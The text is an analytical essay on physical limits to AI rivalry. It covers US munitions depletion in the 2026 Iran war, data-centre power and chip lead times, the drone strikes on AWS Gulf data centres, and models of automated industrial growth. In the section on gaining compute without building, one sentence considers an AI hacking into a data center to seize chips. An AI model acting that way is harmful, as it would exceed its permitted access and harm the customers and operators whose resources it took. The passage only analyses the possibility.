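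Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, followed a similar pattern. American and Gulf forces fired 943 in the first four days, equal to about 18 months of production. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) estimates that the coalition used at least 1,700 over five weeks. If both counts are right, the coalition fired up to 55 percent of those interceptors in the first four days.

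By the ceasefire, the United States may have used more than half its prewar stock of four of the seven munitions CSIS considers most important. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* estimates that it had 30 to 40 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which target ballistic missiles at high altitude, and just under half of its newest Patriots left. Stocks fell further when fighting resumed. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* then put them at under 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAAD interceptors.

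### How long replacement takes

Published estimates of replacement time differ partly because they measure different things. The Payne Institute divides the number of munitions fired by the current production rate, as in the Tomahawk example. The same researchers extend the estimate to the first 16 days in RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*. CSIS estimates when stocks will return to their prewar levels, counting missiles already on order. Its updated May figures appear in the Libertarian Institute's *It Will Take the US Six Years to Replace Critical Munitions* (2026), whose headline is more pessimistic than the estimates it reports.

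| Estimate | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Payne Institute, first 96 hours | Building 375 Tomahawks at the current rate | 53 months |
| Payne Institute, first 16 days | Replacing more than 500 Tomahawks | At least 5 years |
| CSIS, April | Returning seven key munitions to prewar levels | 1 to 4 years |
| CSIS, April | Going from a budget proposal to the last missile of an order | About 52 months |
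| CSIS, May | Rebuilding stocks of two long-range strike missiles, JASSM and PrSM | About 1 year |
| CSIS, May | Replacing SM-3 and SM-6 naval missiles | 2 years |
| CSIS, May | Replacing Patriot and THAAD interceptors | 3 years or more |

The 52-month and 53-month figures are close only by coincidence. The 53 months would shrink if factories made more missiles per year. RTX, which makes the Tomahawk, has announced an increase to more than 1,000 a year, and at that rate 375 missiles would take about four and a half months. The 52 months are a lead time, mostly three years' wait for the first missile and another year to finish the order. Higher output does little to help a government that needs missiles next spring but hasn't ordered them yet.

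Official sources give much less detail about replacement than about targets. Oliverio (2026), in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, reported in September that the Pentagon gave contractors 21 days to submit plans for raising output and hasn't disclosed their answers. It has announced goals, and in August it signed framework agreements to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production, according to Giangreco (2026), in *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 of the newest Patriots a year by 2030, up from about 600. The American military has received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023 and expects deliveries to resume by April 2027.

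Some of the delay is physical. One engine maker supplies the Tomahawk and several other cruise missiles, and a single American plant makes the oxidizer for solid rocket motors. China controls 98 percent of the production of gallium, a metal used in radars and guidance systems, and has banned its export to the United States. Many small suppliers have also disappeared over the past two decades, according to *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America's Munitions Ramp* (Andersen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026).

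But some of the delay comes from institutions. Weeks into the war, defense companies told the Payne Institute's researchers that they hadn't increased production because nobody had placed funded orders. They had lost money on earlier promises and wanted firm commitments. A government could remove that delay much faster than it could open a second oxidizer plant, so the wartime record probably overstates how slowly a fully committed country would resupply.

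### Whether the opening burst or endurance decides

These figures can be read to mean that slow production hardly matters, because stockpiles allow a short burst of strikes at machine speed, which may be enough. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within a week, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 percent, although Iran may also have been saving its weapons. Once Iran's air defenses were weak, American planes could switch from missiles that cost millions of dollars to bombs that cost less than $100,000. CSIS concluded in April that the United States had enough munitions to continue this war under any plausible scenario.

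A thousand strikes in a day didn't settle the war, even against a country with far weaker forces and no comparable AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Khamenei's son took over and that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could help choose the next target, but it couldn't identify which targets would make Iran give in.

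A burst of strikes might be more effective against a rival that depends on a few fixed sites. An AI company could lose most of its computing power to far fewer than 1,000 strikes. Iran is a large country with a government that could replace its leader and drones it could launch from many places, so its survival is weak evidence of how such a company would fare.

The Payne Institute's researchers favor the other reading, that endurance decides the outcome. They argue that the side that can replace its most important weapons fastest has the advantage, which they call "command of the reload". In the article on the first 16 days, they warned that the United States was a month or less from running out of THAAD interceptors. This was somewhat too pessimistic, because if 35 percent were left after 39 days, those would have lasted another three weeks at the average rate of use.

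Both sides use fewer munitions after the first exchange, so extrapolating from the opening days exaggerates the problem. Endurance hasn't decided the war so far. The United States has kept fighting with cheaper weapons, and its depleted stocks may matter most in a different conflict. CSIS warns that a war with China would use up munitions faster than this one, and that American stocks were already too small for such a war before February.

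Depleted missile stocks matter for AI rivalry because a conflict may have more than two sides. A country that fires its best missiles in a week is weaker for years against everyone else, and a third party can see this and plan around it. The country's AI could still pick thousands of targets a day, but its military would have far fewer weapons to hit them with. This supports the view that physical bottlenecks slow AI rivalry more strongly for a second war than for the first.

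Ukraine can quickly replace the small first-person-view drones its soldiers rely on, because its workshops build them in large numbers, mostly from cheap commercial parts. These drones reach only about 20 miles, so they were of little use to American forces attacking Iran. The American military has a long-range drone, LUCAS, that costs $35,000, about a hundredth of the price of a Tomahawk. But its warhead weighs only 40 pounds, and the United States didn't have enough of the drones to match Iran's salvos.

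An army that can replace its weapons quickly can keep attacking instead of saving them after the first few days. CSIS notes that Russia has routinely launched as many as 700 missiles and drones at Ukraine in a day, a level Iran kept up for two or three days at most. But if both sides can resupply quickly, neither has to stop. The war in Ukraine had just entered its fifth year when the bombing of Iran began.

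## How fast a rival can add or lose computing power

Factories take years to enlarge a stock of AI chips or missiles. Unlike missiles, chips can be reused, so a chip that trained a model in the morning can help plan a cyberattack in the afternoon. A shortage of new chips therefore slows a rival only if its existing chips aren't enough for its next move.

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, reports on its page *AI energy use* that the world's AI data centers could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. One more gigawatt would have added about 3 percent. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for the computing hardware.

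### From a decision to a working gigawatt

A company that wants another gigawatt of computing capacity needs land, a connection to the grid, transformers, a source of electricity, a building and chips. Most of the delay comes from the electrical equipment.

In several major markets, the wait for a grid connection exceeds four years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that put the median wait above five years, but that queue consists mainly of power plants asking to supply the grid. Large electricity users wait in separate queues. In Texas, their requests grew from 63 to 226 gigawatts during 2025, and data centers accounted for 77 percent of the total.

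Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive in the United States, or three to five years for the biggest, according to a mid-2026 article in The Next Web. That average dates from a survey that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie carried out in the second quarter of 2025, according to Foley & Lardner. A few months later, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) found signs of improvement, though lead times were still two to three years. They had been about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found that procurement times for transformers and cables had almost doubled in four years.

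Analysts quoted in pv magazine (May 2026) put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. Two and a half years is therefore a fair guess for an ordinary large transformer, and five years is the top of the range.

A new gas-fired power plant may take even longer because turbines are scarce. *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, by Wood Mackenzie analysts Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers, estimates that the United States gets about 10 gigawatts of turbines a year, while 14 American utilities have committed to 64 gigawatts of new capacity. That capacity would take more than six years of deliveries. Even gas projects on a fast track for grid connection were not expected to start running until 2030 or 2031.

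Some of this delay comes from turbine makers' caution. They remember the last collapse in orders, and Seiple and colleagues report that the manufacturers won't expand much without confidence in 20 years of steady demand. A government in a serious conflict could guarantee the purchases, as it could for missiles. The shortage may also be smaller than it looks, because some buyers may be placing the same order with several suppliers, according to The Next Web.

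Construction itself is quicker, as Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Epoch AI dates the stages of each project from permits and satellite images, and normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, so a rival has little chance of building such a site in secret.

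Suppose a company already owns the land and orders everything else on the same day. The times below are round numbers based on these estimates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 48 months |
| Large transformers | 30 months |
| Building, up to the finished roof | 18 months |
| Fitting out the building and installing the chips | 5 months after the roof |
| Delivery of the chips | 6 months |

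Fitting-out has to wait for construction, but the other steps can run in parallel, so the building is ready after 18 + 5 = 23 months. It then stands idle until the grid connection arrives in month 48. If the company buys a site that already has a connection, it only has to wait for the transformers and can start in month 30. If it also reserved transformers in advance, it can start in month 23. An AI that halved the construction time would save nothing in the first two cases and nine months in the third. Some sites open within two years, even though the average transformer takes longer than that to arrive, because their owners secured power early or generated it themselves.

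### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that buying tens of thousands of AI chips takes roughly half a year. Existing factories can supply one gigawatt of chips, but a much bigger order requires more factory capacity. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon, made mostly by the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three of those years. Once a factory is running, each batch of silicon takes months to produce.

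High-bandwidth memory, which feeds AI chips data fast enough to keep them busy, is also scarce. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, a company that gets an extra gigawatt of chips will be taking some of them from other buyers. This can still change who is ahead, because a company that outbids a competitor gains chips and leaves the competitor with fewer.

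Lack of money isn't the main reason there are so few chip factories. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that the chip designer Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for three years of investment by the chipmaker TSMC. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the enforcement chips take nearly a year to make and would have to come from existing factories.

The United States and China face different bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a site that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant data center in Tennessee. China has less trouble with power, because its electricity demand kept growing by about 5 percent a year and it kept the factories and workers needed to meet that demand. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to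 more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. China could stop these sales in a day, but the effect would be gradual because the transformers already delivered would keep working.

### Why bigger steps take longer

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of computing power because each increase in scale runs into a slower bottleneck:

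| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

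The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year per tenfold increase.

The delays add up because investors won't risk everything at once. They pay for one tenfold increase, wait to see whether it makes money, and then decide on the next. If each increase took a year, three in a row would take three years. If the first took a year and each later one took a year longer than the one before, they would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years. By this reasoning, Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar collection of chips, which current growth would produce around 2030, won't exist until about 2035. It concedes that each tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the three increases would take four years.

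Investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. They appear to be racing to order new data centers before the last ones have paid for themselves. Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

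However, current plans suggest that growth may slow over the next two years. The power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The largest site under construction, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That increase over about 18 months would mean capacity doubling only every 16 months. A company could still beat that pace with a site it hasn't started yet, but it would have to build very quickly.

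### Ways around the queue

Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has added computing power the fastest. It finished the first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, without waiting for the grid to supply all the power. E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* reports that the site first ran on more than 30 gas turbines, each the size of a truck trailer, which operated for nearly a year without pollution controls or air permits. Environmental groups argue in a lawsuit that this was illegal. Operating without permits let xAI start sooner, but it still had to find the turbines.

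xAI's second site, Colossus 2, grew almost as quickly as its first. It had no working computers at the end of February 2025. By October Epoch AI put its capacity at the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of computing power, and by November 2026 its computers could draw about 946 megawatts. Other companies also use on-site gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites Meta's Hyperion site and OpenAI's Stargate, which will probably rely more on the grid later.

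On-site power is harder to use on a large scale. A plant that serves one data center has to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand by itself, so the IEA calculates that it needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned for American data centers, but only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. Because turbines are so scarce, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centers in general. One company can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building its own plant, but if they all try, they will have to wait for turbines instead.

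An AI data center's power use can jump by more than half of its capacity within a second, and batteries can absorb these jumps. Batteries could also help a data center connect to the grid sooner, if it agrees to draw less from the grid when other customers need the power.

Researchers disagree about how much the supply of electricity limits computing capacity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest limit on American capacity. Works in Progress argues that the country has enough energy but can't connect new data centers to it fast enough. In December 2025, Epoch AI's newsletter argued that electricity was less of a bottleneck than most people think.

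Prices support Epoch AI's side, at least for a rich company. Seiple and colleagues report that new gas plants cost about $2,700 per kilowatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. Even with 70 percent extra capacity, the plant would cost about $4.6 billion, compared with $30 billion for the computing hardware. A company with that much idle hardware would pay double for electricity to run it.

But companies can't buy turbines that haven't been made. About 12 gigawatts of American data center capacity was due to open in 2026, and only around a third of it was under construction when Digital Watch summarized the figures. The shortage affects the industry as a whole, but the leading AI companies have mostly found ways around it. The leaders matter more than the average in an AI rivalry, so national figures probably make the race look slower than it is.

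### Gaining computing power without building

The main objection to all these lead times is that a rival may not need to build anything.

AI companies divide their chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for training could increase its training capacity fivefold by switching the rest to training, as soon as the software is ready. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about two years. The company can make this switch only once, and it would have to turn its customers away, which would be a serious loss in ordinary business but perhaps a minor one in a potentially decisive conflict.

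A company can add computing power much faster by renting a data center than by building one. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity at the first Colossus data center, even though the owner's AI models compete with Anthropic's. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the deal covered more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, available "within the month". Epoch AI, which puts the cost of the site at $12.9 billion, assumes that Anthropic was using it by June 1. Building a similar site usually takes one to two years.

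The chips a company can rent may not suit its purpose. Colossus mixes several types of chip, which made it inefficient for training xAI's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic uses it to run finished models instead, which may still help with training by freeing other chips. A more serious weakness of renting is that the owner can cut off access. If SpaceX and Anthropic were in a real conflict, Anthropic would lose the site as quickly as it gained it.

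A government could seize data centers on its own territory in an afternoon, though it would need the operators' staff and passwords to get much use out of them. An AI that hacked into a data center could use the chips there, but it would have trouble taking a large share of them for long, because paying customers would notice that their work had slowed down.

Better software also lets each chip do more work. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which leaves roughly a sevenfold gain (10 / 1.4) from software and other improvements. At that rate, a company that received no new chips for a year could still do about seven times as much of the same work.

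The efficiency gain is smaller for harder work. Tasks such as generating video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and companies keep moving to harder tasks. A more efficient method improves a company's position relative to its rivals only until they learn it too. If one side has 10 gigawatts and the other has 5, and both become seven times more efficient, the first still has twice as much computing power.

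Rivals' ability to reassign or rent existing computing power considerably weakens the view that physical bottlenecks keep AI rivalry slow. Lead times limit how much computing power exists in the world, but they don't stop a particular rival from doubling its share within a month. They matter more once everyone has reassigned and rented all they can.

### What the strikes on Gulf data centers showed

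The weaker side in that example could match its rival by building five gigawatts of capacity, which would take years, or by disabling five gigawatts of its rival's, which might take minutes.

In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting had done further damage. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

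Amazon's estimates of the repair time got worse as it learned more. At the end of April, it expected restoration to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It was working on replacements but gave no date.

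AWS groups its data centers into zones and keeps the zones separate so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separating zones works well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can choose to hit several at once.

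Most customers nevertheless resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. This took much less time than replacing the buildings, which may take years. For these customers, the loss was more like a successful cyberattack on a firm with clean backups than the destruction of a factory.

An AI company could recover in the same way if it had enough sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a current or future user of at least six large data centers. Rapid growth also protects a company, even though destroyed sites can't be rebuilt quickly. Suppose a company has 10 gigawatts of computing power, adds another gigawatt every month, and loses half its capacity in an attack. It is set back five months, provided that the new sites still open on time. A company that suffered the same loss with nothing under construction would have to start building new sites and wait years.

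This protection fails if the attacker also hits the construction sites or the chip factories. If TSMC's leading factories were lost, nearly everyone would be unable to add computing power for years, so whoever had the most chips at the time would keep the lead.

The Gulf strikes are limited evidence of what an attack on a leading AI company would do. The data centers that were hit served ordinary businesses, and most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iranian drones. But that is starting to change. Epoch AI's list includes an OpenAI site in the Emirates that should have the capacity of 2 million H100s by January 2028, more than any site in the world had in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centers, which would be harder to hit but would presumably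 take longer to build.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The memory shortage will be a useful test, through the end of 2027, of whether new chip production sets the pace of the rivalry. If the AI companies that receive the most new chips pull ahead, it does, and people can follow the rivalry by watching factories and construction sites. If the lead instead changes hands within weeks because a company found a better method, rented a competitor's data center or moved its chips from serving customers to training, then the time needed to build new capacity is a poor guide to how much warning people would get.

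The clearest evidence about losses would come from a leading AI company suddenly losing a third or more of its computing power to an attack, a seizure or a canceled lease. The company could regain its place within a few months only by renting capacity, reassigning what it had left and finishing sites already under construction. If it did, destroying data centers would cause an expensive delay but not decide the rivalry. If it was still behind two years later and waiting for electrical transformers, an attack lasting a few minutes would have decided the rivalry.

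## How fast automated factories could multiply

Factories take years to add capacity partly because they need human workers, who can't be manufactured. If AI could run every plant and robots could do the physical work, an economy could build its own workforce along with everything else. The resulting industrial explosion would start later than an intelligence explosion, but once it began, the delays of 2026 might not last long.

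The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In part one of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he assumes that machines replace every worker and that nothing else about production changes.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For each of 398 industries, the tables list how many dollars' worth of each good the industry uses up to make a dollar of output. Binder adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and how fast these wear out.

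He then leaves out household consumption and foreign trade, so that everything the economy makes goes back into production. If the economy grows at a constant rate g, then for every good

output = amount used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock.

In matrix notation this is x = Ax + Dx + gKx. The vector x lists each industry's output, and A, D and K give, per dollar of output, the inputs used up, the capital replaced and the capital required. Only one growth rate, g, lets the equation hold with every industry producing something. This Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can keep growing if it reinvests all its output. The solution for x gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

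Take an imaginary economy that makes only steel and machines. Making $100 of machines a year uses up $50 of steel and requires $75 of installed machines. Making that $50 of steel requires another $50 of installed machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy therefore has $125 of machines installed, spends $12.50 of its yearly output replacing old ones and has $87.50 left for expansion:

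g = 87.5 / 125 = 0.7 a year.

The doubling time is 0.69 / g, which here is about one year.

The two industries have to be the right size for each other. If the steel mills had only $25 of machines, they would make $25 of steel, enough for $50 of new machines. After replacing $10 of worn-out machines, the economy would add $40 to its stock of $100. It would grow at a rate of only 0.4, with half its machine factories idle, until the mills caught up.

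### What each constraint costs

Binder estimates that the American economy would double in 1.1 years if labor were free and plants kept their present hours. He also considers emergency use, in which plants run day and night as in a wartime mobilization but stop for maintenance, and round-the-clock use, in which they never stop. The table shows the effect of adding his constraints one at a time.

| | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time |
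|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Adding the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Adding construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Every real factory has some downtime, so nine months is a limit rather than a forecast. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two schedules.

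Robots cost little in this model because they work nearly every hour of the year. At $30 an hour, a robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so one that costs $30,000 pays for itself in six weeks. In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth in emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. That is a larger effect than he described in August, when he wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

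The allowance for energy also looks generous. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Before any construction delays, an economy run entirely on solar panels and batteries would grow at 0.45 and one run on nuclear power at 0.50, both well below the 0.70 in the table. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is not enough. The headline estimate of 1.2 years therefore fits an economy that keeps burning coal and gas for a while, and a government that feared losing to a rival might well choose to do that.

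Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with an economy that has a single industry. Suppose each unit of capital produces q new units a year, and each new unit waits T years before it enters use. The capital entering use today was made T years ago, when the economy was smaller, so

g = q × e^(−gT).

With q = 0.8 and a wait of half a year, the growth rate is 0.59. With a wait of two years, it is 0.38. Better technology can't fully make up for the wait. If q doubles to 1.6 and the wait stays at half a year, growth rises only to 0.98. (The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders buy their materials gradually.)

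### Changing over from today's economy

These rates all assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, compared with 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals make up 0.6 percent, compared with nearly 7 percent. Like the imaginary economy with too few steel mills, the United States would have to build up its weakest industries first.

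Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast automated industry could grow if people's consumption never fell below its present level. Machinery and metals output could double within months because it starts so small. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand, since power plants need a lot of capital and the country already has many of them. Binder therefore uses energy to measure the whole economy. Energy output can't double within two years of full automation, even if everything people don't consume goes into expansion.

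If construction delays average half a year and half of output is saved, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With a one-year delay and 30 percent saved, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots would reach about 20 million by the fourth year if plants ran in emergency use, and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

By these estimates, physical bottlenecks would slow an automated economy for roughly four to seven years, after which it would double every year or so.

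A small investor could start the same process. Part 2 also has a simpler model in which investors build a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years if they put in 13 percent of the country's output each year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. For the United States, 0.1 percent is around $30 billion a year, less than the price of one gigawatt of AI servers. The model assumes the new sector can buy whatever machinery it needs and grows at full speed from the start, so twelve years is probably too short. Even so, investing less than a hundredth as much only slightly more than doubles the time.

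### Forethought's estimates

Forethought used two rougher methods to estimate that the number of robots would initially take one to a few years to double. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

One method compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its factories and machines. Forethought gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but evidently meant trillions. Official data in *Gross Domestic Product*, from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, put manufacturing output at $2.68 trillion that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $2.81 trillion of fixed assets in nondurable manufacturing alone, which excludes cars, machinery and metals. A total of $5.4 trillion for all manufacturing would be about a sixth of the $33.7 trillion that FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* lists for all American businesses.

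The mistake doesn't change the result, because both figures are too small by the same factor. Manufacturers take 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years to produce the value of their own capital. If new machines started working immediately, growth would compound and the capital stock would double in 0.69 × 2.1 ≈ 1.4 years. But much of that output is food, fuel and medicine, which can't become factories, so the ratio doesn't include the changeover that takes up most of Binder's first doubling.

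Forethought's second method calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. At that pace, though, companies would have to build new robot factories in weeks. Allowing for longer construction times brings the estimate back to one or two years, and cheap AI design work might shorten it to about one year.

The tenfold gain from AI-directed human labor, which Forethought's forum summary says could happen within a few years, is the product of three guesses:

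- Individual workers become twice as productive, since the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become three times as productive, because that is how far the top firms are ahead of the average.
- Twice as many people do manual work after AI takes over office jobs.

These multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down. The guess about firms looks too high. Part 3 of Binder's series cites data in which a plant more productive than 90 percent of its industry makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. It attributes only about a third of such differences to things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. That implies a gain of about 1.2-fold rather than threefold, which lowers the total to under five. The extra manual workers would also need machines to work with, but even a fivefold rise would be enormous.

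### From a year to weeks

Binder's first two parts assume that technology stays fixed, so they probably understate how fast growth would eventually become. In Part 3, Binder considers only current and past industrial methods, but chooses the ones best suited to cheap robot labor. Automated firms wouldn't need offices or payroll departments, and they could return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. For example, an American steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but much less capital, a trade-off that would be worthwhile if robots did the work. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

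Forethought finds that costs across the economy halve with experience each time output doubles about three times. If robots followed that pattern and doubled twice as fast each time their cost halved, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so something else would have to stop the acceleration.

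Forethought suggests that the doubling time for robots might ultimately fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves that fast. But rats can reproduce without mining iron or building chip factories, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a whole industrial economy could double as quickly.

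Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar answer from physics. An economy can't grow faster than its power plants can produce the energy needed to build more of them. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers design them to last for decades. Thin panels built to last one year could produce the energy used to make them in days. After including factories, transport and delays, Binder finds that such a power system could double in ten days to a month. He thinks robot and chip production may well be harder to speed up because the supply chains are much longer.

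### Chips, permits and the last human jobs

These numbers show what would be physically possible, not what would happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder wrote in August that AI was not yet close to doing everything people can do, and that he had failed to automate his own job.

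Skeptics have long argued that land, energy and capital take time to accumulate however clever the machines are. According to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, even South Korea's capital stock, which grew fast by historical standards, grew by only about 13 percent a year. At that pace, a stock grows to about three and a half times its size in a decade. The same post argues that a tenfold increase in ten years would be far too expensive with present technology, although better technology could make it feasible. Binder disagrees about present technology. A tenfold increase in ten years requires a growth rate of only 0.23 a year, less than half his figure of 0.59. He attributes slower growth in the past to a shortage of workers to staff new factories, which made building them faster pointless.

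Automation may not have to be complete for production to grow many times over. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works only if those people can learn the job and agree to do it. In a conflict, the people doing the remaining tasks could hold up production.

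Chips are the most serious gap in the model. A reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of Part 1, expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long construction times by starting more factories. He conceded that he hadn't studied the chip industry in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector.

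Long construction times make that remedy very expensive. If chip capacity has to double every year and a new factory takes four years to build, the factories under construction must have 15 times the capacity of all those already running. If a factory took six months to build, they would need only about 40 percent of the running capacity. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but nobody has built a leading-edge chip factory nearly that fast.

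Binder also has to guess how many chips it would take to replace each worker. He relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central value, the data center equipment to replace a worker costs about $3,300. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power, the equipment would cost $330,000, or more than four years' wages at $70,000 a year. Falling computing costs would help, but the explosion might not start until AI became cheap enough.

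Part 3 assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and builds everything at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. It also counts only the time needed to make transformers and turbines, not the time buyers spend on waiting lists. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded those industries, but at the start a buyer and all its competitors would face the same lists as in 2026. The first doubling is therefore more likely than later ones to take longer than Binder estimates.

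### Outgrowing a rival

Binder gives the example of two equal powers whose economies can both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other only half. If each reinvests a constant share, and the second reinvests a share s, the ratio between them after t years is

e^((1 − s) × 0.8 × t).

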